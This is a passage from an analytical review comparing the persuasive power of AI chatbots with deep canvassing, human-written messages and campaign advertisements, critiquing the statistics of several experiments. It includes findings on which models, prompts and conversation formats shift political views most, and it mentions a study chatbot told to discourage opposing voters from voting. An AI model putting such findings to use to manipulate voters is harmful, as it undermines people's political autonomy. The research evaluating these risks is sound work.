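The later door-to-door conversations had about half the effect of the Miami ones. Kalla and Broockman attribute this mainly to the organizations being less experienced, and they had registered that expectation in advance for the transgender experiments. Small first studies that find an effect also tend to overstate it, so 0.08 is probably a better guide than 0.16 to what a new campaign could achieve.

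The effect on views of immigration policy lasted for months. It was 0.11 standard deviations after about a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. This canvassing took place before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. In the experiments on transgender issues, showing participants an opposing advertisement partway through the follow-up survey left the effects essentially unchanged.

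Much of the change on immigration came from supporters becoming firmer. The average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, while the share they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points (p = 0.058). Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that a campaign would need very many conversations to move public opinion or change an election.

### Stories, listening and length

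The immigration experiment tested whether the stories were necessary. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew, or about their own immigration, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. In the short version, they left out the stories but still asked for voters' views, corrected misconceptions and made arguments. The short version had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

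Removing the stories also shortened the conversation from 11 minutes to 5, so length could explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations didn't work better in their second experiment. In that experiment, one group of voters watched and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing a confrontation over a restroom, and another group also exchanged personal stories with the canvasser. The conversations averaged 7.7 minutes in the first group and 10.5 in the second, and had the same estimated effect. But the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference, and even the shorter conversation lasted longer than the failed one about immigration.

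In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorized immigration. To separate the effects of storytelling and listening, the researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised attentive, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it didn't add to persuasion. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concludes in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) that listening has interpersonal value but may do less to change minds than many had assumed.

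The voter doesn't seem to need to tell a story either, since the video worked in the second experiment. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested several storytelling strategies separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. A story can also work without a conversation. Chen and colleagues showed survey participants a three-minute recording of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should pay in-state tuition. They chose the recording because it had been very persuasive in research by Santoro and colleagues. It raised support by 0.35 points on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.20 points after five weeks.

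In the abortion experiment, Broockman and colleagues estimated a precise null effect. Kalla and Broockman cite this as a case where the narratives failed to persuade, and leave open whether the method would work on topics such as climate change, where few people have a relevant personal story.

### Issues and party cues

Deep canvassers usually discuss an issue without asking for a vote or naming a party. This fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that party loyalty limits ordinary campaigns, but none of these experiments randomly varied whether the canvasser discussed an issue or a candidate, or whether they named a party. The short immigration conversation was also about an issue and had no detectable effect, which suggests that avoiding candidates isn't enough.

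Talking about a candidate sometimes works too. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France* describes visits on behalf of François Hollande, the Socialist candidate for president in 2012. The visits reduced the combined vote share of two right-wing candidates by 3.14 points in the precincts assigned to canvassers. The researchers think canvassers changed what undecided voters believed about Hollande's quality, not which policies they preferred.

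The evidence on deep canvassing for a US presidential candidate is thin. *Deep Canvassing in a Pandemic*, a guide from the campaign consultancy The Campaign Workshop, reports that phone conversations by People's Action in 2020 reduced Trump's margin by 3.1%. It also repeats a claim that the program was 102 times as effective per person as the average presidential persuasion program, but that ratio means little because the average program's effect is so close to zero. The 3.1% figure, if accurate, is more useful than the ratio, but the guide reports it secondhand.

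### Canvassing as a baseline for chatbots

Deep canvassing is a closer comparator for a chatbot than a leaflet or an advertisement, because canvassers and chatbots can both respond to what the other person says. Chen and colleagues built their chatbot's instructions from canvassing training materials. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to recount, but the video experiment suggests that it could persuade people with someone else's story.

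Canvassing still differs from AI chat in its medium. A canvasser has a face and a voice, and walking away from a person at the door is harder than closing a chat window. Among people who answered, the phone effect was half the doorstep effect, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medium because the people phoned were those whom canvassers hadn't reached or who lived outside the canvassing area. Experiments in which human canvassers type their messages remove the difference in medium, but they also remove any advantage the canvasser gains from being there in person.

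The people who take part differ too. In the immigration experiment, 30% of the people on the canvassers' list came to the door, and about 70% of those reached in the full version completed the conversation. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 (just under 1%) wrote at least two messages. The canvassers' list was already selective, since fewer than 4% of the voters invited to the first survey had completed it. But a campaign could use deep canvassing without that survey, while a chatbot campaign would still need people to click.

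Canvassing costs more per conversation than a chatbot does. At the illustrative price of $3 per attempted visit, if 70% of the people reached finish the conversation, each completed conversation costs about $14 when canvassers reach 30% of their list and $21 when they reach 20%, excluding training and other fixed costs. Long conversations also reduce the number of people each canvasser can reach. According to a primer from Bernalillo Dems, a county branch of the Democratic Party, one deep canvassing program made 25% fewer contacts than conventional canvassing, which would raise the cost per contact by a third. Chen and colleagues paid between $2.39 and $3.68 per chatbot conversation, including recruitment, although they counted anyone recruited through Meta who sent even one message.

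Timing can also distort the comparison. The canvassing experiments first measured attitudes days after the visit, while most chatbot studies measure opinion as soon as the chat ends. The teacher's recording lost over 40% of its effect in five weeks, so comparing a chatbot's immediate effect with a canvasser's later one would favour the chatbot. Researchers could avoid this by using the placebo design for both. For the chatbot, they would send everyone the same invitation to chat, randomize the topic only after people accept, and survey the treatment and placebo groups weeks later without mentioning the chat.

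## AI messages compared with human-written text

Replacing a canvasser with a chatbot changes the medium, the setting and the people who take part. Written messages allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can show similar people a text on the same topic and vary only who wrote it. Most such experiments have found AI text and human text about equally persuasive. Other experiments use AI text as the baseline for a conversation with an AI.

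### Who wrote the human text

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared messages written by ordinary people with messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models from 2022. In each of two experiments, 50 people from the survey platform Prolific wrote a message in favour of a policy they supported, and the model wrote 50 messages from the same prompt. The researchers promised $100 to the person who wrote the most persuasive message, an average of $2 per writer.

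Other participants then read one of these messages, or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing, and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The effects below are in points relative to the neutral text.

| Policy | Average words (AI / human) | AI text | Human text | AI minus human (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on smoking in public places | 189 / 158 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
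| Ban on assault weapons | 285 / 242 | 1.81 | 2.35 | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

The AI and human-written messages covered exactly the same topics, but the AI messages were almost a fifth longer. If longer messages contain more arguments, the extra length favoured the AI.

The experiments also don't rule out a real difference. Weighting the two results by their precision gives an average difference (AI minus human) of −0.3 points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 0.7. The human messages moved opinion by about 2.7 points, so the AI messages could have been anywhere from about half as persuasive to about a quarter more persuasive.

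Both figures describe an average message, but a campaign would try to use its best one. In another condition, Bai and colleagues had people choose the most promising of five AI messages. The chosen messages moved opinion 0.94 points more than randomly selected AI messages did (−0.01 to 1.88). Bai and colleagues didn't select human messages in the same way, so the fair comparison is still the one in the table.

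Anthropic published a similar comparison in 2024. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, didn't differ statistically in persuasiveness from arguments by human writers. Each generation of Claude models had been more persuasive than the last. The researchers, led by Esin Durmus, used 28 topics on which people were less likely to have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, according to the news site DailyAI.

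Chen and colleagues (2025) credit Anthropic with what appears to be a measurement of people's support for a claim before and after they read an argument. But they note that repeat participants were much more common among readers of the human arguments, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they read. Anthropic also compared averages across claims, not AI and human arguments for the same claim. If some claims are easier to argue for than others, a difference between topics could be mistaken for a difference between authors. Bai and colleagues avoided both problems by counting each participant once and testing one policy at a time.

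Even expert human writers don't seem to be more persuasive than AI. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 participants, GPT-4's messages rivalled those of human persuasion experts and did better on some issues.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-4.5, outperformed human writers in two experiments on charity appeals. The writers in one experiment had an academic background in behavioural science, and those in the other were laypeople with a financial incentive to raise the most money. Participants could give away part of a $0.10 bonus, so the experiments measured behaviour as well as opinion, though with very little money at stake. Parity between AI and human text may therefore describe models up to about 2024 better than current ones.

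### Model size and the human benchmark

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive text. They generated 720 messages with 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The 25,982 US participants read one message or none, then gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues.

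A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would outperform one with 300 billion by less than one point. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded people about as well as the two largest.

The likely reason is that small models often failed to write a coherent message on the right topic and the right side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so they could not improve on either measure. This analysis was exploratory, and coherence may be a proxy for an unmeasured quality. The researchers didn't train any of the models to persuade.

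None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human benchmark, but that benchmark consisted of only ten messages, one per issue. Academic researchers had written them for an earlier study, with no prize at stake. The human and AI messages argued for the same positions, and all were meant to be 150–250 words long. However, each model's average included everything it wrote, whereas the researchers had already found the human messages persuasive.

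Ten messages also give an imprecise average, however many people read them. The persuasiveness of messages in this experiment had a standard deviation of 3.42 points after accounting for differences between models and issues. If human messages vary as much, the average of ten has a standard error of 3.42 ÷ √10, or about 1.1 points, from the choice of messages alone. Another set of ten could easily have put the human benchmark 2 points higher or lower. Bai and colleagues used 50 human messages per topic, so the choice of messages affected their averages much less.

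### Pooling the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuasion was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

About 76% of the variation between the estimates behind that average was more than chance would produce, so the true difference seems to depend on the setting. If the 12 estimates were about equally precise, these figures imply that the true difference varies between settings with a standard deviation of roughly 0.11, and is between −0.2 and 0.2 in most of them. Where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 6 points, more than the whole effect of any message in the table above. The meta-analysis therefore supports parity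 on average, but it can't predict the difference in a new setting.

The average also mixes several kinds of comparison. Five of the 12 estimates come from live conversations, including two in which Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos. Another two use readers' ratings of vaccination messages. Only the remaining five compare AI text with human text by measuring people's own opinions or intentions.

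Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the type of model, the topic, and whether the AI could respond to the person. No factor was significant on its own. When they tested all three together, conversations were 0.49 standard deviations more persuasive than single messages. But this analysis fitted six parameters to 12 estimates, and also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. They warn that it may be fitting noise, so experiments that directly compare conversations with single messages are better evidence.

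### What conversation adds to AI text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest direct test. In three UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Two of the experiments included a 200-word message as well as conversations with the same model. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Text alone | Extra effect of conversation | Increase over text |
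| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 48% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report a 41% increase for GPT-4o, but this doesn't match their figure of 6.1 points for the text, since the increase of 2.94 points is 48% of 6.1. On either calculation, a short text produced most of the effect of a conversation.

The extra effect may be due to the amount of argument participants read rather than the AI's ability to respond. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which also had conversations of about seven turns, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words in one experiment and 757 in the other. If the UK conversations were similar, participants in them read at least three times as much argument as those who got the text. Researchers could separate the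 two explanations by having another group read the transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain as much material but no replies to the reader.

### An experiment that found no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different conclusion. In two US experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom, GPT-4 argued against participants' existing opinions. It did so in one of four ways:

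- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it made arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The persuasive conditions generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the tailored message nor the conversations were clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest condition and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

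The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. If a conversation increases an effect of 2.5 to 4 points by half, it adds only 1.25 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people in each condition of each experiment, and estimate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They could have missed a gain proportionally as large as the British one, but not a gain of 3 points. Low precision can't fully explain the conflict, though, because the single messages did slightly better than the conversations in some comparisons.

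The conversations also differed. Six turns is close to the British average of seven, but the American treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes. Argyle and colleagues also tried to keep the arguments similar while varying how the AI presented them. When they had GPT-4o summarize each AI text in one sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly across conditions. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the AI present more facts and arguments, this design would remove much of its advantage. But a one-sentence summary doesn't record how much evidence a text contains, so we can't tell from the summaries whether that happened.

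The choice of model may matter as much as the format. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than those with the August 2024 version. That gap is larger than the gain from talking to GPT-4o instead of reading its text. The American experiments used GPT-4, which is older than both versions.

The outcome questions differed as well. The British participants rated statements of the opinion the AI argued for. The American immigration questions covered border spending, the number of immigrants and business visas, and an argument about one of these may not change people's views on the others. This could explain why the American effects were smaller in every condition, and smaller effects make differences between conditions harder to detect.

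The studies mostly agree that tailoring messages to the reader adds little to their persuasiveness. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between GPT-4 messages adapted to each reader and generic ones. The much larger British experiments detected a gain from personalization of only 0.43 points on an effect of 8.5. The American experiments were far too small to detect a gain of that size. An evaluation that gives personal data to the AI but not to the human writer is unfair in principle, but these results suggest that this would rarely decide the outcome.

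### Why ratings of persuasiveness aren't enough

Researchers can ask readers how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring their opinions before and after they read it. This costs less and needs fewer people, because each person can rate several texts. But a rating doesn't measure an effect relative to a baseline, since people who read no message have nothing to rate. At most, ratings could show which of two messages is more persuasive.

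There is some evidence for using ratings of how effective people think a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found that these ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe argues in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) that such correlations can't show that the better-rated message is also the more effective one. The correlations describe differences between people, while a comparison of AI and human text concerns differences between messages.

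A message's rating may not reflect how much it changes readers' opinions. In an invented example, two people read message A and two others read message B. Each person rates the message out of 10, and the researcher records how many points their opinion moves.

| Message | One reader | Other reader | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rating 4, moves 0 | Rating 8, moves 4 | Rating 6, moves 2 |
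| B | Rating 2, moves 2 | Rating 6, moves 6 | Rating 4, moves 4 |

For each message, the reader who gave the higher rating also changed their attitude more, and the correlation between rating and attitude change across the four readers is 0.6. Yet message A has the higher average rating and half the effect of the other message. This can happen when a message is pleasant or well written but contains nothing new to its readers, or when people give high ratings to arguments they already agree with.

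Bai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real data. Readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed and more logical than the human authors, by about 3.5 points out of 100, and as less angry, by 7 points. They thought the human authors told more vivid stories. Knowing who wrote what is unlikely to explain these impressions, because 94% of the AI's readers believed a human had written the message. The two sets of messages still had about the same effect on opinion.

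Professionals also have trouble predicting which messages will persuade. Chen and colleagues claim that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate, citing O'Keefe's 2018 work and a 2024 study by Broockman and colleagues, *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. "Rarely" is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis unless it refers to the ranking of messages. If it does, the findings are consistent, because a person's rating is some guide to that person's reaction even if ratings are a poor way to choose between messages. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' perceptions.

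Measured changes in opinion rank messages more reliably. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So if an AI text changes attitudes more than a human text does, it will probably change behaviour more too. The ranking doesn't show how much more, because the effects on behaviour could all be smaller and still come in the same order.

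### What a static baseline isolates

When topic, length and selection match, comparing AI text with human text isolates the quality of the writing. The result still depends on how good the human writers are. Beating 50 people who are competing for $100 is weaker evidence of unusual ability than beating experts who can test and revise their drafts. The comparison also doesn't measure the AI's advantage in volume. A model can write hundreds of messages in the time a person needs for one, which would matter even at equal quality to a campaign that could test them all and keep the best.

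Comparing AI conversation with AI text measures the effect of the whole conversational format, including the extra words and time. Like other comparisons with forced exposure, it doesn't test whether people would choose to talk to a chatbot about politics. If conversation is 50% more persuasive per person, a text that reaches 1.5 times as many people has the same total effect.

Even if AI text is as persuasive as human text, and AI conversation is 50% more persuasive than AI text, it doesn't follow that AI conversation is 50% more persuasive than human persuaders in general. Those results would show only that an AI that can reply is more persuasive than a human who can't, and a human who could reply might gain just as much over a written text. The equality between AI and human text also holds only on average and mostly for older models, and the experiments behind the two comparisons used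 different people, issues and models.

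## AI conversations compared with campaign advertisements

Advertisements are a more practical baseline than prize essays, because campaigns already use them to reach millions of people. Researchers have compared chatbots with advertisements indirectly, by taking the effect of advertisements from earlier research, and directly, by randomly assigning people in one experiment to watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot. The direct comparisons found no overall AI advantage in March 2025 and a clear one in August 2025, but it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to better AI.

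### Chatbots in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known indirect comparison. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and rated their preference again. The researchers ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland around the 2025 elections there, and with 500 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

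In the American experiment, the chatbots moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect in Massachusetts reached double digits. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Chatbot argued for | Change from before to after the chat | Difference from the opposing chatbot |
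| --- | --- | --- |
| Harris (US) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| Trump (US) | 1.4 (0.6 to 2.3) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Carney (Canada) | 5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 7.2 (4.5 to 9.9) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |

In Poland, the differences between the opposing chatbots were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

Neither column uses a no-persuasion control. The last column combines the effects of two chatbots arguing opposite sides, so it is larger than the effect of either one. Advertising experiments usually subtract the answers of people who saw no political message, so the first column is the closer match. But that column has no comparison group, so it includes any change from answering the same question twice.

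### Setting the result beside advertisements

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, say the American effect of 2 to 3 points is larger than the average effect of political advertising. They cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's survey experiments on American advertisements but give no figure from them. They also write that AI persuasion works on a different scale from advertising, which they say shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. That figure comes from Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, so the second comparison is between a survey result and results from real campaigns.

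The researchers have described the size of the advantage in different ways. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, calls the American effect "substantially bigger" than one would expect from video advertisements. The published peer reviews of the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), include a passage the researchers added to their discussion, in which they concede that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential election. Both descriptions can be true. For example, if an advertisement moves people by 1 point and a chatbot moves them by 2, the chatbot is twice as persuasive but the difference is only 1 point.

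The peer reviews also include a dispute over whether advertisements are the right benchmark. Reviewers Vargiu and Nai first argued that research on the minimal effects of campaigns was irrelevant to a study of conversations, and recommended research on persuasive conversations instead. Lin and colleagues replied that the research on conversations that they knew of was about prejudice and policy issues, while the research on advertisements was about presidential elections. The reviewers accepted this. The baseline could match either the study's format or its outcome, and for candidate preference, matching the outcome probably matters more.

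In survey experiments, the size of a persuasive effect depends heavily on the outcome, because people change their minds about a tuition policy much more easily than about Donald Trump. Three policy advertisements that Chen and colleagues tested in March 2025 moved opinion by 10, 10 and 19 percentage points. Those effects are five to nine times the pro-Harris chatbot's 2 points, but the ratio is meaningless as a comparison of advertisements with AI.

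### The objection to indirect comparison

Even when two studies measure the same outcome, an advertisement's effect in one may not carry over to the other. In 2026, Chen and colleagues raised this objection to the comparisons by Lin and colleagues and by Argyle and colleagues, because the participants and experimental settings differed from those in the advertisement studies.

Some of these differences favour the chatbot. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who join survey panels and choose to take part in studies of AI may be easier for AI to persuade. Effects were larger among participants who trusted AI more and smaller among those more involved in politics. Participants also chose the topic that mattered most to them, which viewers of an advertisement can't do, although the researchers note that people may already have heard most of the arguments about it.

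A second task may also have made the chatbot less persuasive in the US experiment, where it was instructed to discourage supporters of the other candidate from voting. Lin and colleagues suspect that this produced a mixed message, and they removed the instruction for the experiments in Canada and Poland.

The larger effects in Canada and Poland are even harder to compare with advertisements. Lin and colleagues suggest that people there knew less about the candidates than Americans knew about Trump, and that opinions may be easier to change in a multi-party election. Either condition would probably make advertisements more persuasive too, so an American estimate for advertisements is a poor baseline for chatbot conversations in Canada.

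### Four experiments by one group

Direct comparison avoids these problems because similar people answer the same question on the same day. Most of the evidence comes from two papers by overlapping teams, both cited here as Chen and colleagues. The evidence is easiest to follow in the order the experiments were run.

| Date | Chatbots | Human comparator | Issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three-minute video | Tuition |
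| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds | Tuition, minimum wage, restrooms |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | 43-second advertisement, on tuition only | Tuition, minimum wage |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | None | Tuition, minimum wage |

"Tuition" is a proposal to let undocumented immigrants pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Except in November, the persuasive content was for that proposal and against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The restroom messages supported letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. All participants came from Prolific, and no control group got persuasive content.

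### No overall advantage in the first two experiments

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher, which had done well in earlier research. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349, averaged across three questions about immigrants and college costs, each on a five-point scale. After five weeks, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. Both kept about 56% of their initial effect, so the timing of the survey did not affect the comparison.

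The data are still consistent with a moderate AI advantage. The reported p-value of 0.601 implies a standard error of about 0.027 for the immediate difference and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.07, so the chatbot could have been up to a fifth more persuasive than the video. The interval is wider after five weeks, when the advantage could have been over a third.

Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so in March 2025 the researchers used real campaign advertisements instead. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the message's side, with standard errors in parentheses. The differences don't exactly equal one column minus the other because the researchers estimated them separately.

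| Issue and length of advertisement | Advertisement | Chatbot | Chatbot minus advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum wage, 30 seconds | 9.7 (1.6) | 12.5 (1.6) | 2.6 (1.7) |
| Tuition, 43 seconds | 19.1 (1.9) | 20.3 (1.9) | 1.4 (2.0) |
| Restrooms, 60 seconds | 9.8 (1.6) | 6.0 (1.6) | −3.6 (1.6) |
| All three | | | −0.1 (1.0) |

The paper's text gives the pooled difference as 0.001 percentage points, but 0.001 is a proportion, so the advertisements moved opinion 0.1 percentage points more than the chatbot did. The 95% interval for the chatbot's advantage is about −2.1 to 1.9 points (−0.1 ± 1.96 × 1.0). The advertisements moved opinion by an average of 12.9 points, so an advantage of 1.9 points would be about 15% of their effect. The experiment rules out a large average advantage for this chatbot over these three advertisements, but not a small one.

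The result also differed by issue. The chatbot did better on the minimum wage and worse on restrooms, and the three differences vary more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.02). Applying the result to other issues therefore requires allowing the true difference to vary from issue to issue. This roughly doubles the standard error and raises the largest plausible AI advantage to about 4 points, or 30% of the advertisements' effect. That figure is very rough because it is based on only three issues.

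The restroom advertisement also accounts for the advertisements' overall lead on the five-point scale. It outperformed the chatbot by 0.131 points, while the chatbot was 0.030 points ahead on the minimum wage and 0.033 behind on tuition. Without the restroom issue, the pooled difference is almost zero.

### A clear advantage in August 2025

The third experiment had 12,988 participants and four newer models. On tuition, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9) and the advertisement by 13.5 (1.3), so the chatbots were 6.8 points, or 50%, more persuasive. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10 points for this difference. That assumption is cautious because the estimates share a control group. On the five-point scale, the effects were 0.569 for the chatbots and 0.415 for the advertisement, a 37%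 advantage for the chatbots.

All four models beat the advertisement, with effects from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues also tried two prompts, one that told the model only to persuade and one that told it to rely on information. The lead was smallest for GPT-4.1 with the information prompt, whose effect of 16.0 points was not clearly larger than the advertisement's. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of people in the chatbot groups gave no final answer, compared with 0.4% of those who watched the advertisement. This difference is too small to explain a gap of 6.8 points.

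The result is good evidence that these chatbots were more persuasive than this advertisement, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that newer models are more persuasive than advertisements, while older models only matched them.

The tuition advertisement was the same 43-second video in March and August, and participants came from the same platform and answered the same question. The chatbots' effect on the share of supporters was 20.3 percentage points both times, but the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. If the advertisement's true effect had stayed the same, a change that large would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. On the five-point scale, the advertisement's effect fell by 0.095 points and the chatbots' rose by 0.093, so both contributed about equally to the change in the difference between them.

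Perhaps the August participants were harder to persuade, and the newer models were good enough to make up for it. The August sample was somewhat more liberal than the March sample. Chance may also have made the advertisement look better in March than it was, or worse in August. The comparison within August is valid either way, but the claim that the models improved relies on comparing August with March.

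The chatbots' instructions changed too. In December 2024 the researchers told the chatbot to keep each reply to 60 words, and they used similar prompts in March, when the median chatbot wrote 281 words in total. In August the median was 614 words. The newer chatbots may have done better partly because they could say more.

The repeated test also shows how far an indirect comparison can go wrong. If the researchers had used the March estimate instead of showing the advertisement again in August, the chatbots' lead would have been 1.2 points (20.3 − 19.1) instead of 6.8, and they would have concluded that AI and advertisements are about equally persuasive. The March and August studies had the same platform, question and video, and largely the same researchers, whereas Lin and colleagues' chatbots and the advertisements in earlier studies had much less in common.

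### A borrowed and reweighted baseline

On the minimum wage, the August experiment had to use a baseline from March. The researchers had planned to show the same 30-second advertisement as in March, but a technical fault made it appear as a blank page. They moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group, which was reasonable because those people had seen no persuasion. This left no human comparator on that issue, so they took the advertisement's effect in March, 9.7 points, and adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

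The adjustment is a form of reweighting. It gives more weight to March participants who resemble the people in the August sample, and less to those who don't. The researchers then compare the weighted averages:

adjusted effect = weighted average among those who saw the advertisement − weighted average among the control group

Each weighted average is the sum of weight × outcome divided by the sum of the weights. Statisticians call this a Hájek estimator.

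Reweighting the old sample to match the new one can change the average effect even when nobody's response changes. Suppose half the old sample is conservative and half is liberal, and an advertisement moves conservatives by 14 points and liberals by 4, for an average effect of 9 points. If the new sample is 30% conservative and 70% liberal, each conservative in the old sample gets a weight of 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5) and each liberal a weight of 1.4 (0.7 ÷ 0.5). The adjusted effect is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7 points.

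In the study, reweighting reduced the advertisement's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so their lead grew from 3.9 points to 7.7, and about half of the reported lead comes from the adjustment. The chatbots went from 1.4 times as persuasive as the advertisement to 2.3 times. They are ahead even without the adjustment, with an interval for that lead of about 0.5 to 7.3 points.

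The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond to the advertisement the same way in both studies. The researchers checked ten characteristics, including age, sex, party, ideology and views on abortion and guns, but not prior opinion on the minimum wage, which both surveys asked about. If the weights also leave it out, they omit the characteristic that probably matters most for whether someone ends up opposing an increase.

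The 39% fall is also surprisingly large, given that the researchers describe the average differences between the samples as small. The standard error fell from 1.6 points to 0.8, although weighting normally makes an estimate less precise because some people count for more than others. The conclusion that the chatbots beat the adjusted figure would still hold with the original standard error.

The tuition advertisement offers a rough check on the adjusted figure. Its effect fell by 29% when the researchers measured it again in August. If the minimum wage advertisement's effect had fallen by the same share, it would have been 6.9 points, which is closer to the adjusted figure than to the original. But the two advertisements argued for opposite political sides, so a change in the sample could have affected them differently.

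### No advertisement for the newest models

The fourth experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no human comparator. The researchers said they omitted one because the models in the August experiment had already beaten the human messages, and because reliable estimates of human persuasion were available from a very similar setting. The second reason is hard to accept because the estimate for the tuition advertisement had changed so much between March and August.

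In August, the chatbot argued for the same position with everyone, including people who already agreed, but in November it always argued against the participant's existing view. This difference changes who can be persuaded and by how much, so an advertisement's effect in August is not a suitable baseline for November.

Grok 4, the only model in both experiments, shows the problem. On tuition, its effect was 18.8 points in August, above the advertisement's 13.5. In November its average was 12.0, which would put it below the advertisement. The November figure has a standard error of 7 points because it combines two directions of persuasion with very different results, so the drop is not firm evidence of a real change. Still, the order of Grok and the advertisement can reverse without a change in either.

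The prompt can make a difference of similar size. GPT-5's average effect in November was 20.4 points with the plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could have placed GPT-5 above or below a fixed advertisement benchmark of 13.5 points, depending on the prompt.

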